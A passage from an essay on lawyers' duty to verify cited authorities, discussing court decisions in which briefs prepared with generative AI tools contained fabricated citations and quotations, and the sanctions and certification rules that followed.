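Bird and Hills tie an expert's duty to what the audience expects, and court rules leave little doubt about what a judge may expect when a lawyer signs a filing. A senior lawyer can ask a junior to do the reading, just as Matilda, the cancer doctor, can ask her student Nancy to look at the scans. But by signing, the senior lawyer tells the court that somebody has done the reading and accepts responsibility if nobody has.

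### Real decisions that say something else

A dispute over legal fees in Delaware shows that a corrected brief can still misrepresent the cases it cites. In January 2026, the defendants in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the brief and hadn't checked the citations. He filed a corrected version that kept statements the cited courts had never made and only removed the quotation marks around them.

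The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a real Delaware decision, for the claim that fiduciaries (people who manage something on others' behalf) almost always have a personal financial stake in line with the organisation's. *Perconti* is about using company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that claim.

Without the quotation marks, Rollo was no longer claiming that the court in *Perconti* had used those words, but he was still claiming that it had recognised the principle. It hadn't, and he would have had to read the decision to find that out. Rollo told the court that the authorities were real and supported his arguments, and complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with him first. Vice Chancellor Lori Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations.

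Rollo had first blamed a paralegal's review. Will wrote that the duties of candor and reasonable inquiry are "nondelegable", and that a lawyer can't meet them by relying on a paralegal, much less an AI program. According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, it later emerged that a junior lawyer had also worked on the citations and that the tool was Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product. Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Will ordered him to pay $2,500 himself but spared the firm, which had a policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

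The lawyer's clients had already won the dispute in February, so the false citations didn't change the result, but Will still held him responsible for them. That makes sense if the lawyer's signature is a promise about how he prepared the brief, because winning the dispute doesn't mean he kept that promise.

Judges make mistakes about real cases too. The appendix to *Ayinde* says that Castel imposed $5,000 on each of the two lawyers in *Mata* and on their firm, but he imposed a single $5,000 penalty on all of them together. The mistake doesn't affect the reasoning in *Ayinde*, and anyone can correct it by reading the last page of Castel's opinion. Demir notes that AI hallucinations have now been documented in judges' orders as well. Those hallucinations could do more damage, because later lawyers may cite the orders as authority.

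### What judges accept

None of these judges objected to the use of AI itself. Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance, and Will said much the same. If Schwartz had used ChatGPT to find a real case, then read it and cited it accurately, nobody would have had grounds to complain about how he found it.

So courts don't require a lawyer to have learned the law from the case cited. Lawyers often start with what their client needs to argue and then look for a decision that supports it. This is fine if they read the decision before citing it, as Anna did with the trial report for her handout.

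Courts also have some protection against selective searching, because the other side is looking for contrary cases. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases they know of that are likely to affect the outcome, even if those cases hurt their client. Someone using a chatbot has no opponent looking for sources that contradict its answer.

Once a lawyer has cited a real case accurately, the lawyer can rely on the earlier court's reasoning without defending it personally, because the judge can read it. This also suggests how people can defer to the dead. The judges who decided an old case can't answer questions about it, but they left written reasons, and living judges can defend, limit or overrule their decision.

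Saying that the tool supplied a citation may excuse a lawyer from a charge of lying, but it doesn't justify the claim, and the judge still has no authority to apply. The explanation can affect the penalty. The High Court accepted that Al-Haroun's solicitor hadn't realised that the cases were fake, so it didn't begin contempt proceedings against him, but it still referred him to his regulator. Lawyers who admit the problem promptly also tend to fare better than those who defend the citations. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who blamed invented quotations on a draft filed by mistake and didn't mention that he had used AI. Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor.

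Some rule-makers now want lawyers to certify explicitly what their signatures already implied. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A proposal in Texas would require signers to state that their citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". All three requirements cover whether an authority supports the claim as well as whether it exists, so a brief like Rollo's would violate them, as would one like Schwartz's.

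An English tax case summarised in *Ayinde* shows an acceptable way to answer someone who doubts that a cited case is real. Mrs Harber, who was appealing against a penalty without a lawyer, had given the tribunal nine decisions that didn't exist. When the tribunal told her it couldn't find them, she asked how it could be sure that the tax authority's cases were any more genuine. The tribunal replied that the tax authority had supplied the full text of each judgment, and that anyone could look them up on public websites.
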